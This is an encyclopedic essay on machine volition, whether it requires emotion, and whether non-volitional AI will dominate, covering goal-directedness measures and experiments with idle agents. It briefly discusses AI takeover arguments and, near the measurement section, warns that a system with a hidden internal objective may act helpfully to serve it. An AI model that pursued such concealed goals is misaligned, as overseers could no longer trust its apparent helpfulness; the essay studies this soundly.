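# Volition, emotion and goal-directed agency in artificial systems

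## The two claims and the terms they use

Volition is acting from one's own ends, and starting to act without waiting for an instruction each time. For example, a person shows volition when they get hungry, decide to cook and walk to the shop. Whether a machine could show volition is a question for philosophy of mind, neuroscience and computer science. The question has some practical importance because AI systems now carry out long tasks by themselves. Two claims often appear together in answers to it.

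The emotion claim is that a machine could act of its own will only if it had something like desires or emotions. The dominance claim is that the machines that dominate will be those without a will of their own, because goal-directed agency is harder to build than competence and near-human competence does not need it. Goal-directed agency means choosing actions because of their expected effect on a goal, and adjusting them when circumstances change. "Dominate" means making up most of the capable systems that people build and use, not ruling over people.

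The philosopher Margaret Boden's writing shows how easy it is to slip between the two subjects. In her 2018 essay *Robot says*, Boden argued that AI is kept from becoming all-powerful by computers' inability to have needs, cravings or desires, rather than by any lack of intelligence. The New York Times obituary that Currier (2025) reposted in *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* quotes her as writing that robots "certainly won't want to" take over, since a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". She infers that computers want nothing because they feel nothing, and that they therefore won't take over. Her argument leaves open which kinds of machine people will mostly build, which is the subject of the dominance claim.

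### Affect, emotion and feeling

Affect is the broadest of the three terms. It covers any state with a positive or negative character, which psychologists call valence, and so includes moods, emotions, pleasure and pain. An emotion is a shorter episode that concerns a situation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives emotions two functions, interpretation and reorganisation. A person interprets an event as new, relevant, controllable or somebody's fault, and the emotion depends on that interpretation, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. The emotion also reorganises how the person thinks and acts. In fear, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act, and these changes last longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood.

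A feeling is affect that someone consciously experiences. In principle, an internal state could serve both of the functions above without anyone feeling anything. A "functional emotion" is a state that plays the role of an emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. In Goldenberg and Gross's view, a system without conscious feeling could still have emotions. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to build emotion into AI, similarly defines its subject as emotion states inside a system's representations and decisions, without implying that the AI feels them as a human would.

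Other writers use the words differently. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms calls affect the elemental form of consciousness, in which a creature feels a fall in expected uncertainty as pleasure and a rise as unpleasure. Two people who both say that an agent needs affect can therefore mean quite different things.

Non-specialists are also asked to make these distinctions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asks which capacities sentience requires and lists valenced experience, emotions, acting on desires, and free will as separate answers. Somebody who holds the emotion claim thinks these capacities are connected, at least in that nothing could have free will without some of the others.

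### Language models, reward and agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its parameters are a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of such steps, the model can continue almost any text, and further training usually teaches it to follow instructions. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, Chai and Railton (2025) still describe most current systems as essentially prediction machines, though they add that these show some capacity to generalise to new cases.

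Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of examples. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. This score is called the reward. AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go, learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy. For chatbots, the score often comes from human raters. Li and colleagues describe how the model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses to produce more of the kind people prefer.

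A "reward" is a number that an algorithm uses to change the system. The word suggests a treat, but nothing in the procedure requires the system to enjoy the number or even to represent it. Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out that training leaves behind some state that works like a want. Whether it does is a factual question about the trained system.

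Chatbots and agents differ partly in the program around the model. A chatbot replies to a prompt and then does nothing until the next one. An agent usually runs a model inside an agent loop, a program that lets the model act through tools such as a web browser, see the result and choose its next action until it stops. In Chai and Railton's example, a user asks an agent to buy a film ticket for a given evening. Without further prompting, the agent checks schedules and reviews, considers what it has learned about the user's preferences, and buys the ticket.

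In that example the agent chose the steps and the user chose the end. A goal that comes from a user, programmer or prompt is an assigned goal; an endogenous goal arises from the system's own states or needs. Chai and Railton note that humans still specify most of the end goals of AI agents, and leave them freedom over sub-goals and plans. So a system can have a good deal of goal-directed agency and not much volition. (How much counts as "not much" depends on the grades of volition, which the next section sets out.)

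### The argument from emotion

Set out as an argument, the emotion claim has two premises.

1. Volition requires desire.
2. Desire requires emotion.

It follows that a machine without emotion has no volition. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But the conclusion applies to a particular machine only if that machine has no emotion, and whether language models have emotion has become a contested empirical question.

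A desire, on the broadest definition, is a state that moves an agent to bring something about. Premise 1 draws support from the standard theory of action. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises that theory as saying that desires, beliefs or emotions drive action and reasons guide it, which lists emotion alongside desire rather than as a kind of desire. For software, the paper sets this theory aside and adopts a minimal notion of agency, which requires only that a system is distinct from its environment, can start actions there, and has goals that guide its behaviour. An article in Communications of the ACM defines an act of volition as whatever yields a goal, and treats formal primitives such as "desire" as things to derive rather than assume. If that is the right order, desire is a product of volition and cannot be a precondition for it.

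Premise 2 is easier to challenge than premise 1. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of such states, and concludes that there are good reasons to see many AI systems as having them. The definition does not mention emotion. If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a mind that feels no curiosity but seeks out odd information "passionlessly", as a strategy, because it has worked out that such information often proves useful later. If such a mind is possible, and it is hard to see what would prevent it, then at least some pursuit of ends needs no emotion in the ordinary sense. A defender of premise 2 can answer that this pursuit only resembles desire from the outside. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, in effect grants this distinction, because it uses "want" of AI agents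 in a purely behaviourist sense and does not claim that an AI feels anything when something thwarts its goal.

Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by "emotion", so the argument has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, desire requires a functional emotion, which is an internal state that sets priorities, interrupts what the system is doing or biases its choices. In the strong version, desire requires feeling.

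The weak version is easier to believe and excludes fewer machines. If a few well-placed variables can perform the function of an emotion, an engineer can meet the requirement, and the claim becomes design advice. The strong version excludes every machine that feels nothing, however well it plans. Solms is its most prominent defender in the current literature on artificial agents. In *Conversation with Mark Solms and Chris Fields 4*, one speaker describes a creature facing a situation it has no ready response to. It panics, tries things, and can feel what is working. The speaker says affect thus "underwrites voluntary action".

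Evidence for the weak version does not carry over to the strong one. If people with damage to emotional parts of the brain stopped making sensible choices, that would show that something in the damaged tissue is necessary for making such choices, but not whether anyone has to feel it. If feelings also perform the functions of emotions, the strong version implies the weak one, so a clear case of volition without even functional emotion would refute both.

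The emotion claim is also the basis of a popular safety proposal, which is to build AIs without emotions so that they have no drives that make them compete with people. Yudkowsky (2016) disputes this idea in *Advanced nonagent* and asks its supporters to restate it in terms of utility functions and planning. His standard agent observes the world, builds a model of it, forecasts the results of various actions, chooses one using a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and acts. None of these steps is defined in terms of emotion, so anyone who thinks the agent needs emotion has to say which step would fail without it.

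### The argument from convenience

The dominance claim rests on four premises.

1. Agency does not come free with competence; builders have to add it.
2. Adding it is harder, or less convenient, than building competence.
3. Near-human competence does not need it.
4. Builders take the convenient route.

The argument concludes that non-volitional systems will dominate, but its premises are about agency, not volition. If in ten years nearly every capable system is an agent, and all of these agents work on assigned goals, then builders will have added agency almost everywhere and the fourth premise will look false or irrelevant. Yet machines with goals of their own will still be rare. Anyone who defends or attacks the dominance claim therefore needs to say whether they are counting agents or volitional systems.

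Drexler gives the fullest case for premise 1. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival, so every capacity in an animal exists because it served survival or reproduction. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training methods for how well they perform tasks, and a system's own persistence is not part of the objective. He argues that the default result is "responsive agency", intelligence that acts when somebody prompts it or gives it a role. He accepts that imitation of human text, reinforcement learning, design choices or economic pressure can still produce goal-directed behaviour. The philosopher Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that AI systems will sit there "impassively" if nobody asks them anything. That describes a chatbot well, but it is less clear how it applies to an agent that somebody started last week and left running. *Artificial superintelligence and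 its limits* makes a narrower argument about goals, that a specialist like AlphaZero cannot become a general agent.

Chai and Railton reject premise 1 more or less directly. They regard agency as central to how AI becomes more intelligent, because a system tests its expectations and learns from its mistakes by acting. Yudkowsky worries that agency may arrive unnoticed. A system that imitates people closely enough may have to imitate their planning too, and a system under heavy reinforcement may come to plan internally because the policies that plan score best.

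Premise 2 has less argument behind it than the other premises, and Drexler's essay does not depend on it, since agency could be optional and still easy to build. A basic agent loop is a short program. Getting a model to behave reliably inside that loop for days is a different and probably much larger job, and the premise is more plausible when applied to that job.

For premise 3, *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* says that agents do not seem strictly necessary for transformative capabilities, and that humans should supply the volition. Drexler proposes such an arrangement, in which some models draft plans, people choose among them, and other models carry out bounded tasks or check the results. The "tool AI" tradition takes a similar approach. The main objection concerns long tasks. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* quotes a comment that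 reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, so whatever does the task has to keep replanning. The reply in the same discussion is that a system could succeed at long-run goals without its core parts wanting anything.

Premise 4 is a prediction about people. Chai and Railton cite an IBM and Morning Consult survey in which 99% of 1,000 developers of enterprise AI were exploring or developing agents. Exploring takes little commitment, and these agents presumably have assigned goals. Still, the result would be surprising if builders found agency too much trouble. Yudkowsky points out that a question-answering AI does nothing about the consequences of somebody else building a more agentic one, so even a correct prediction about numbers might matter less than it seems to.

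### Why neither claim implies the other

Solms accepts the strong form of the emotion claim and thinks engineers can satisfy it. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple, fully deterministic artificial agent shows hedonic place preference. This is an attraction to sources of pleasure without nutritional value, and many scientists take it as a sign of feeling in animals. It is disputable whether it is also a sign of feeling in the agent, but someone who accepted that it is could hold that will requires feeling and that feeling is fairly easy to build. The emotion claim would then give no support to the idea that machines without a will are going to dominate.

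The opposite combination is just as coherent. A person can define desire by its function, decide that a machine does not need emotion to have a will, and still agree with Drexler that training for useful work does not produce a will. His argument is about selection pressures, so it would be the same even if emotion had nothing to do with volition.

People have a reason to hold the two claims together, though. If volition requires emotion, and emotion is hard to build, then volition is hard to build, which supports premise 2 of the dominance argument. But the claim that emotion is hard to build needs its own evidence, and the agent that Solms and colleagues built is, if anything, evidence against it.

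| Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| Volition requires desire | What volition is, and which machines have it |
| Desire requires emotion | Whether a desire must be felt; What brain damage shows about emotion and will |
| Weak version: the emotion is functional | Emotion as a way of controlling action |
| Strong version: the emotion is felt | The claim that voluntary action requires feeling |
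| Present machines have no emotion | Emotion-like states in language models |
| Agency does not come free with competence | Where a machine's goals come from |
| Agency is harder to build than competence | Whether agency is harder to build than competence |
| Near-human competence does not need agency; builders take the convenient route | Whether near-human competence needs agency, and which systems get built |

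## What volition is, and which machines have it

People use the word "volition" for at least three abilities, and a machine can have one without having the others. Assigned pursuit is working towards a goal that somebody else set. A courier does this when carrying a parcel across a city and finding another way around roadworks. Initiative is starting to act without a fresh instruction, as when the courier notices that one customer's parcels always arrive late and phones the depot. End-setting is adopting, revising or giving up one's own final ends, which are the things an agent pursues for their own sake. The courier does this when deciding that looking after a sick parent matters more than the job, and quitting.

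These grades run roughly from the least to the most demanding, but meeting one doesn't require meeting all the earlier ones. An alarm clock goes off by itself but pursues no goal. Someone might rethink a lifelong ambition only because a friend asked about it, which is end-setting without initiative.

### How philosophers and neuroscientists divide up the will

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the least demanding standard. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the idea that we may ascribe mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A person playing against a chess program predicts its next move best by assuming that it is trying to win, and on this view that is enough for the program to have that goal. Because this standard doesn't depend on where the goal came from, it can establish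 little more than assigned pursuit.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use Dennett's stance to the opposite effect. They conclude that the goal-directedness of machine-learning systems is "more apparent than real", because programmers specified the objectives. But if usefulness for prediction is the test, it makes no difference who specified the objective. (It may make the goal less the machine's own, which is a separate complaint.)

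Michael Bratman argues, chiefly in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), that an intention is a commitment that shapes what an agent does after deciding, not simply the strongest desire of the moment. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday stops weighing up whether to go, works out how to reach the airport, and turns down a Friday lunch because it would clash. A software agent that writes a plan, keeps to it over many steps and rejects actions that would wreck it has a state with the same function. This is a demanding form of assigned pursuit and matters for long tasks, but Bratman's account does not distinguish an employee's intentions from a free agent's.

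Harry Frankfurt's account of volition, from a 1971 essay, is the one that bears on end-setting. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving, so when he gives in he feels overpowered. The other acts on whichever craving is strongest and doesn't care which it is. Frankfurt called the second man a "wanton" and put animals and very young children in the same category. A wanton can plan cleverly and act without prompting, so it is capable of both assigned pursuit and initiative.

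Formosa and colleagues report that some philosophers object to Frankfurt because they think endorsing a desire isn't enough. People who grow up under oppression may sincerely endorse the values that oppress them, and we hesitate to call those values their own. Formosa and colleagues therefore add conditions about how a person acquired their values and what choices they had. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but nobody would say he directs his own life.

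Neuroscientists have had to study volition through small decisions, in experiments where people choose between two buttons, press one whenever they like, or prepare to press and then sometimes cancel at the last moment. Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed in 2008 that intentional action has three components: what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it at all. They argued that partly separate regions of the frontal lobes handle the three. The distinction is useful for machines because a system may decide what to do while something else decides when. It explains little about how an agent sets its own ends, since a volunteer who presses a button "whenever she likes" is still following an experimenter's instruction.

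The premise that volition requires desire means something different for each grade of volition. On the broadest definition of desire, even assigned pursuit requires one, so the premise is true but excludes almost nothing. On Frankfurt's account, end-setting requires desires about desires, which is a real restriction. But Frankfurt didn't require any of these desires to be felt, and he allowed that a person can want something without feeling any emotion at the prospect of it.

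### Seven capacities, and what they leave out

Chai and Railton, in the July 2026 update of their working paper, avoid a single definition of an agent. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, and treat an agent as a profile across them. A driverless taxi illustrates all seven:

1. Representation: the taxi detects the road, its own speed and the manoeuvres open to it.
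2. Goal-directedness: it has a destination and spends energy and computation on getting there.
3. Expectation: it estimates how well each available manoeuvre would serve the goal.
4. Decision-making: it selects a manoeuvre on that basis and starts it.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: it strings manoeuvres into a route and checks its progress.
6. Learning: when a street turns out slower than expected, it revises the expectation.
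7. Autonomy: it does all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton think the capacities belong together because a system that has them all can pursue a goal over time and as circumstances change. More sophisticated agents have others too, including memory of particular episodes, self-reflection, affect, and self-regulation by norms.

None of the seven capacities requires the taxi to choose its destination. Even the last, autonomy, is only independence in exercising the other six, so a system could score highly on all seven with an assigned goal. Chai and Railton think agency can also include setting goals, since natural agents form and modify their end goals as well as their plans. They expect flexible agents to do the same because fixed responses work well in recurring situations but badly in new ones.

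A different tradition starts from the agent's own ends. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) contrasts "mechanistic" with "volitional" agency. On the mechanistic view, which Dai takes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent has states that represent the world, states that specify how the world should be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match. A language model plausibly qualifies, because its parameters and activations represent things, its prompt and further training supply the motivation, and it intervenes by producing text.

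The volitional view descends from Aristotle and rests on intrinsic desires. Dai draws it from Charles Taylor, who distinguished weak evaluation, in which an agent asks which action will turn out better, from strong evaluation, in which it asks what sort of agent the motive would make it. Someone who refuses to do something cowardly because they want to be a courageous person is evaluating strongly. Dai holds that AI has no intrinsic desire to be one kind of agent rather than another, and that its decisions don't change it, because running a model leaves its parameters unchanged.

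Dai considers a possible counterexample, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles (a "constitution") and is then trained towards the ones it judged better. This is something like asking which version of oneself would be best. Dai replies that the purpose is still borrowed, because people wrote the principles. Taylor's own example was a computer that is "calculating the payroll" only because we use it for that. If somebody else ran the same program to compute digits of pi, it would be computing pi. He called this derivative purpose and said that people and animals have original purpose.

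The payroll example is less convincing when applied to trained models. What a payroll program is doing depends on its user because the program has no tendencies that favour one description over another. *How to Count AIs* argues that current AI agents already pursue goals that match neither their makers' nor their users', and that these goals emerge from a mixture of training, system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories that nobody fully controls. If so, the user's purpose no longer determines what the system is doing. But the system may still not have adopted the goal in Frankfurt's or Taylor's sense, because a goal that nobody intended may be an accident that the system cannot examine.

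Requiring original purpose may also rule out human volition. If a purpose is one's own only when nothing outside supplied it, people have no purposes of their own, because nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. Formosa and colleagues make a better version of the argument, comparing AI systems to people raised under severe oppression because training imposes the systems' values and the systems lack the ability to criticise and revise them. On this version, the problem is that the systems can't revise their values, which an experiment could at least look for. Dai concedes that nobody can confirm or rule out original purpose or strong evaluation by observation.

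### Six systems

| System | Pursues a goal | Starts without an instruction | Sets its own final ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | Only by reacting to temperature | No |
| Sponge larva | Yes, though nobody assigned it | Yes | No |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Yes, on a routine | No |
| Chatbot | Within a reply | No | Not shown |
| Coding agent | Yes, over many steps | For sub-tasks | Not shown |
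| Agent on a timer | Yes | Yes, but the timer picks the moment | Not shown |

The thermostat is close to one of Chai and Railton's minimal cases, a light switch that responds to motion. The thermostat responds to a stimulus in a fixed way and forms no expectation that it could revise. One can take the intentional stance towards it ("it wants the room at 20 degrees"), but this adds little to a description of its switch.

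A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to anchor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent, and they say the same of a robot vacuum that learns a map of the room and periodically sets off to check for dust. The two have similar profiles, but the larva's goal of finding a reef is endogenous, whereas a user or programmer assigned the vacuum its goal.

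But the larva can't reconsider its goal of finding a reef, and neither can the vacuum reconsider its goal of collecting dust. A goal can therefore originate in an agent without the agent having chosen it, and writers who require an agent to have ends of its own often don't say whether they mean origin or choice. Taylor's position allows for both senses, since he grants animals original purpose but denies them strong evaluation. Some theorists think origin matters most and look for it in a body that has to keep itself alive. Their argument is related to the claim that voluntary action requires feeling.

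Formosa and colleagues would grant basic agency to the larva but not to the vacuum. Their standard is a bacterium, which continuously adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive, and they hold that current AI doesn't meet it. One of their arguments is that language models respond mechanically to prompts and don't learn from experience as it happens. This is true of a plain chatbot but much less true of a coding agent, which runs a test, reads the error, changes its approach and may store a note for next time. Chai and Railton report that most modern agents have components for memory, tool use and continual adaptation. Formosa and colleagues' other argument is that designers specified the objective. That counts against the system setting its own ends, but a system can adapt very well while pursuing an objective it didn't choose.

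A chatbot decides what to say and, when it refuses a request, in some sense whether to comply, but it never decides when to respond. A coding agent takes many steps that nobody specified, such as searching a library's documentation or writing a test, but all of them serve the task it was given.

An always-on agent woken by a timer is the most interesting of the six. Suppose a scheduler starts a model every hour with the instruction to look after a small company's website. On one run, the model finds that a security certificate is about to expire and renews it, though no person asked for the renewal. In Brass and Haggard's terms, the agent decided what to do and whether to do anything, and the scheduler determined when. If the agent can also set its next waking time, it has some control over the timing too, and it seems unreasonable to deny that it has initiative, since people also wake to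 alarms and work through standing duties. Yet adding the timer took only a line or two of code and did not change the model's goals, so finding this kind of initiative in a product is poor evidence that the product has a will in any stronger sense.

### Whether a command already gives a system volition

A participant in an online discussion of AI safety claimed that an artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as people across most tasks) would be incomparably safer if it lacked volition. The participant argued that it would then be dangerous only in the way other powerful technologies are, and that people could slow it down, set stopping points and inspect its planned outputs. Another participant replied that such a system has "volition" as soon as you give it a command, in the sense that it is optimising some output that affects the world. A third complained that we know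 what the word means for people but have no mechanical account of volition that would let us say whether an artificial system has it.

The first two views concern different grades of volition. A command does give a capable system assigned pursuit, and a system that pursues a badly chosen goal very competently could do enormous damage without ever having set an end for itself. So the reply succeeds against the claim about safety, but it fails as a definition of volition. If receiving a command were enough for volition, a soldier who obeys an order and one who refuses it on principle would show the same amount of will in relation to the order, and the word would lose the contrast that people normally use it to draw.

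The third participant also tried to show that volition has little to do with danger, using worldwide causes of death from 1990 to 2019. At least 97% of deaths had causes other than suicide, homicide or conflict, and so didn't come from anyone's volition. This argument is weak. Deaths from disease are common because everyone's body fails, and we can't infer from their number how dangerous a will becomes when it has unusual power.

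The computer scientist Robin Hill takes a stricter view in *Communications of the ACM*. She criticizes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for equating having a goal with volition, when programmers put the goal there. She then looks for where volition could be in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has symbols on a tape, a set of internal states, and rules for moving between them. If volition is data on the tape, a state or a rule, something else had to put it there. A random bit flip would have no prior author, but volition is supposed to be deliberate. She finds that none of these options explains where a goal comes from.

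Hill's search is a good way to show that end-setting isn't an ordinary software component. As an argument that computers can't have it, though, the search has the same problem as the demand for original purpose. If we searched a brain the same way, asking what produced each pattern of activity, we would never find a state without a prior cause. So either people lack volition too, or a system with ordinary causes can have it. If such a system can have it, we have to examine how the system forms and revises its goals rather than look for a first cause.

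### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Two groups have tried to measure goal pursuit rather than argue about definitions. Both use either a goal that the researcher specifies or the best fit among a set of candidate goals.

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a formula. A system is goal-directed towards some outcome to the extent that the hypothesis "it is pursuing this outcome" predicts its behaviour better than chance does. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

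MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *s* is what the system observes before a decision, *d* is the action it takes, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. Each *m* is a model of an agent that pursues the goal with a given level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means. Because the models cover every level of success, a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

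Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse sees which, and it moves. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model then predicts "towards the cheese" with probability 0.8, and its average log score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random scores log 0.5, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options, and one that moves at random has a MEG of zero.

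Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change a system's score on this measure, and a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. In a small simulated grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

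A high score on this measure implies little. A thermostat that always switched the heating correctly would score 0.69 for each on-or-off decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A mouse that always fled the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from accidental.

MacDermott and colleagues list further limits. Any system with fixed responses is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would be uninformative. A researcher who doesn't think of the right goal may also get a misleadingly low score. They also prove that when a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it looks at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For example, an agent that collects money to build a bridge will seem to want the money at least as much as the bridge if money is the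 only route. This matters for end-setting because we can't determine from such behaviour which end is final.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had a different worry. An agent may fail because it can't do a task or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do, and only the second failure is a lack of goal-directedness. They define the quantity as

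GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose that choosing at random produces towers 15 cm high on average, and that a model could reach 17 cm given its skill at measuring but reaches only 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it does its best with them.

The hard part is estimating the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks, and also tested the models on each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. In a separate test, they asked the model to estimate one block's height, and used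 its errors to simulate how well it could have chosen blocks for the tower. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling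 it that its answer didn't matter made it worse, but encouragement came nowhere near eliminating the shortfall.

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The method is the more lasting contribution, because it separates a model's ability from how fully the model applies it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are ambiguous. Training may have taught these models to be brief and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal effectively. High scores are ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that task success becomes a weaker signal as systems improve, since a system with a different internal objective may behave helpfully to serve that objective.

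### Agents left without a task

If a language model had goals of its own, they might show when nobody gave it anything to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran three times, for ten cycles per run. After each cycle, the program immediately restarted the model with its own last message as input. The model could store notes in persistent memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and never started a conversation.

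The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent invented a project and worked on it. In one o3 run, the agent surveyed how ants find food, turned to an algorithm that marks bad routes with a repelling scent, wrote a simulation it could not run, and then listed four bugs in its own code. In four runs, the agent set up experiments on itself. In one Gemini run, the agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first. In the remaining seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, all the Opus runs produced philosophy, and Grok's three runs each showed a different pattern.

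The prompt did much to shape this behaviour, although Szeider calls it unprompted. It told the model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, but it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that must proactively choose what to explore. That is an assigned goal, though a very open one. The operator may also have steered the agent in the Gemini run by explaining that the study was about what "emerges" when an agent is free. The agent then picked emergence as its first topic.

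Of Brass and Haggard's three components, the loop determined when the agent acted and largely determined whether it acted, because a model that finished its turn immediately got another. The model chose the third, what to explore. Different models given the same prompt made different choices, so the prompt alone can't explain them, and training must have left tendencies that appear when the instructions leave the choice open. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture, not real self-awareness. The consistency between runs is less impressive than it sounds, because most runs used settings that allow very little randomness in the output, and there were only three runs per model.

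A tendency would count as evidence that an agent sets its own ends only if it persisted when the prompt changed. Researchers could test this by describing the agent as designed for maintenance or for rest, offering it a way to stop, or giving it a dull task, and then checking whether it returns to the same projects. The 18 runs are consistent with either an agent that has an end of its own or one that obeys an instruction to explore in the style its training favours.

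*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. It compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 trials, the player chose one of six potions as a goal and then tried a sequence of two or four ingredients. The recipes were unknown at first, and some were hidden parts of others, so learning one helped with the next. After the trials, players took a surprise test on all the potions.

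People gradually explored and learned, and differed a lot from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a university student changed this only a little. Choosing among six potions is far from adopting a final end, and resembles the trivial choices open to Raz's man in the pit. But the people had the same six options, and nobody told them about the test or paid them for learning recipes, so most of the effort they put into harder potions was their own choice. A model that brews the same easy potion a hundred times may be treating success on each trial as its assigned goal, although the game left the choice of goal open.

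## Whether a desire must be felt

The emotion claim has two premises, that volition requires desire and that desire requires emotion. The conclusion follows only if "desire" means the same thing in both. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and a definition that makes one premise easy to accept tends to make the other hard to accept.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The premise that volition requires desire goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. According to the modern version, called the Humean theory of motivation, anyone who acts for a reason has a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. For example, someone opens a cupboard because they want coffee and think it is in there, and neither the desire nor the belief would be enough on its own. Mogensen (2025) notes in *Once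 More, Without Feeling* that Humeans usually also claim that people acquire new desires partly because of desires they already have, and that no type of belief is also a type of desire.

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list because it is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because the world is supposed to fit it.

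Michael Smith turned this into a claim about causes in *The Moral Problem* (1994). A belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when the believer sees it open, whereas a desire that the door be shut persists and tends to make the person get up and shut it. Smith then argues that acting for a reason involves having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit, and that any such state is a desire. He concludes that whoever acts for a reason has a desire.

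This argument doesn't mention feeling. Its standard for desire is also low, because even a thermostat's setting has the right direction of fit. The heating changes the room to match the setting, rather than the setting changing to match the room. Humeans can reply that a desire must combine flexibly with many beliefs, which a thermostat setting can't do, but meeting that requirement takes more intelligence, not emotion.

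Hume called all motives "passions", but he thought many of them were calm, so his use of the word supports the emotion claim less than it seems to. His examples included kindness to children and a general wish for what is good. He wrote that calm passions are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation", and that people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. A calm passion is therefore not far from a functional emotion. But Hume thought that even calm passions involved some faint feeling, so he wasn't claiming that an agent could do without feeling.

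### Reasons without a prior desire

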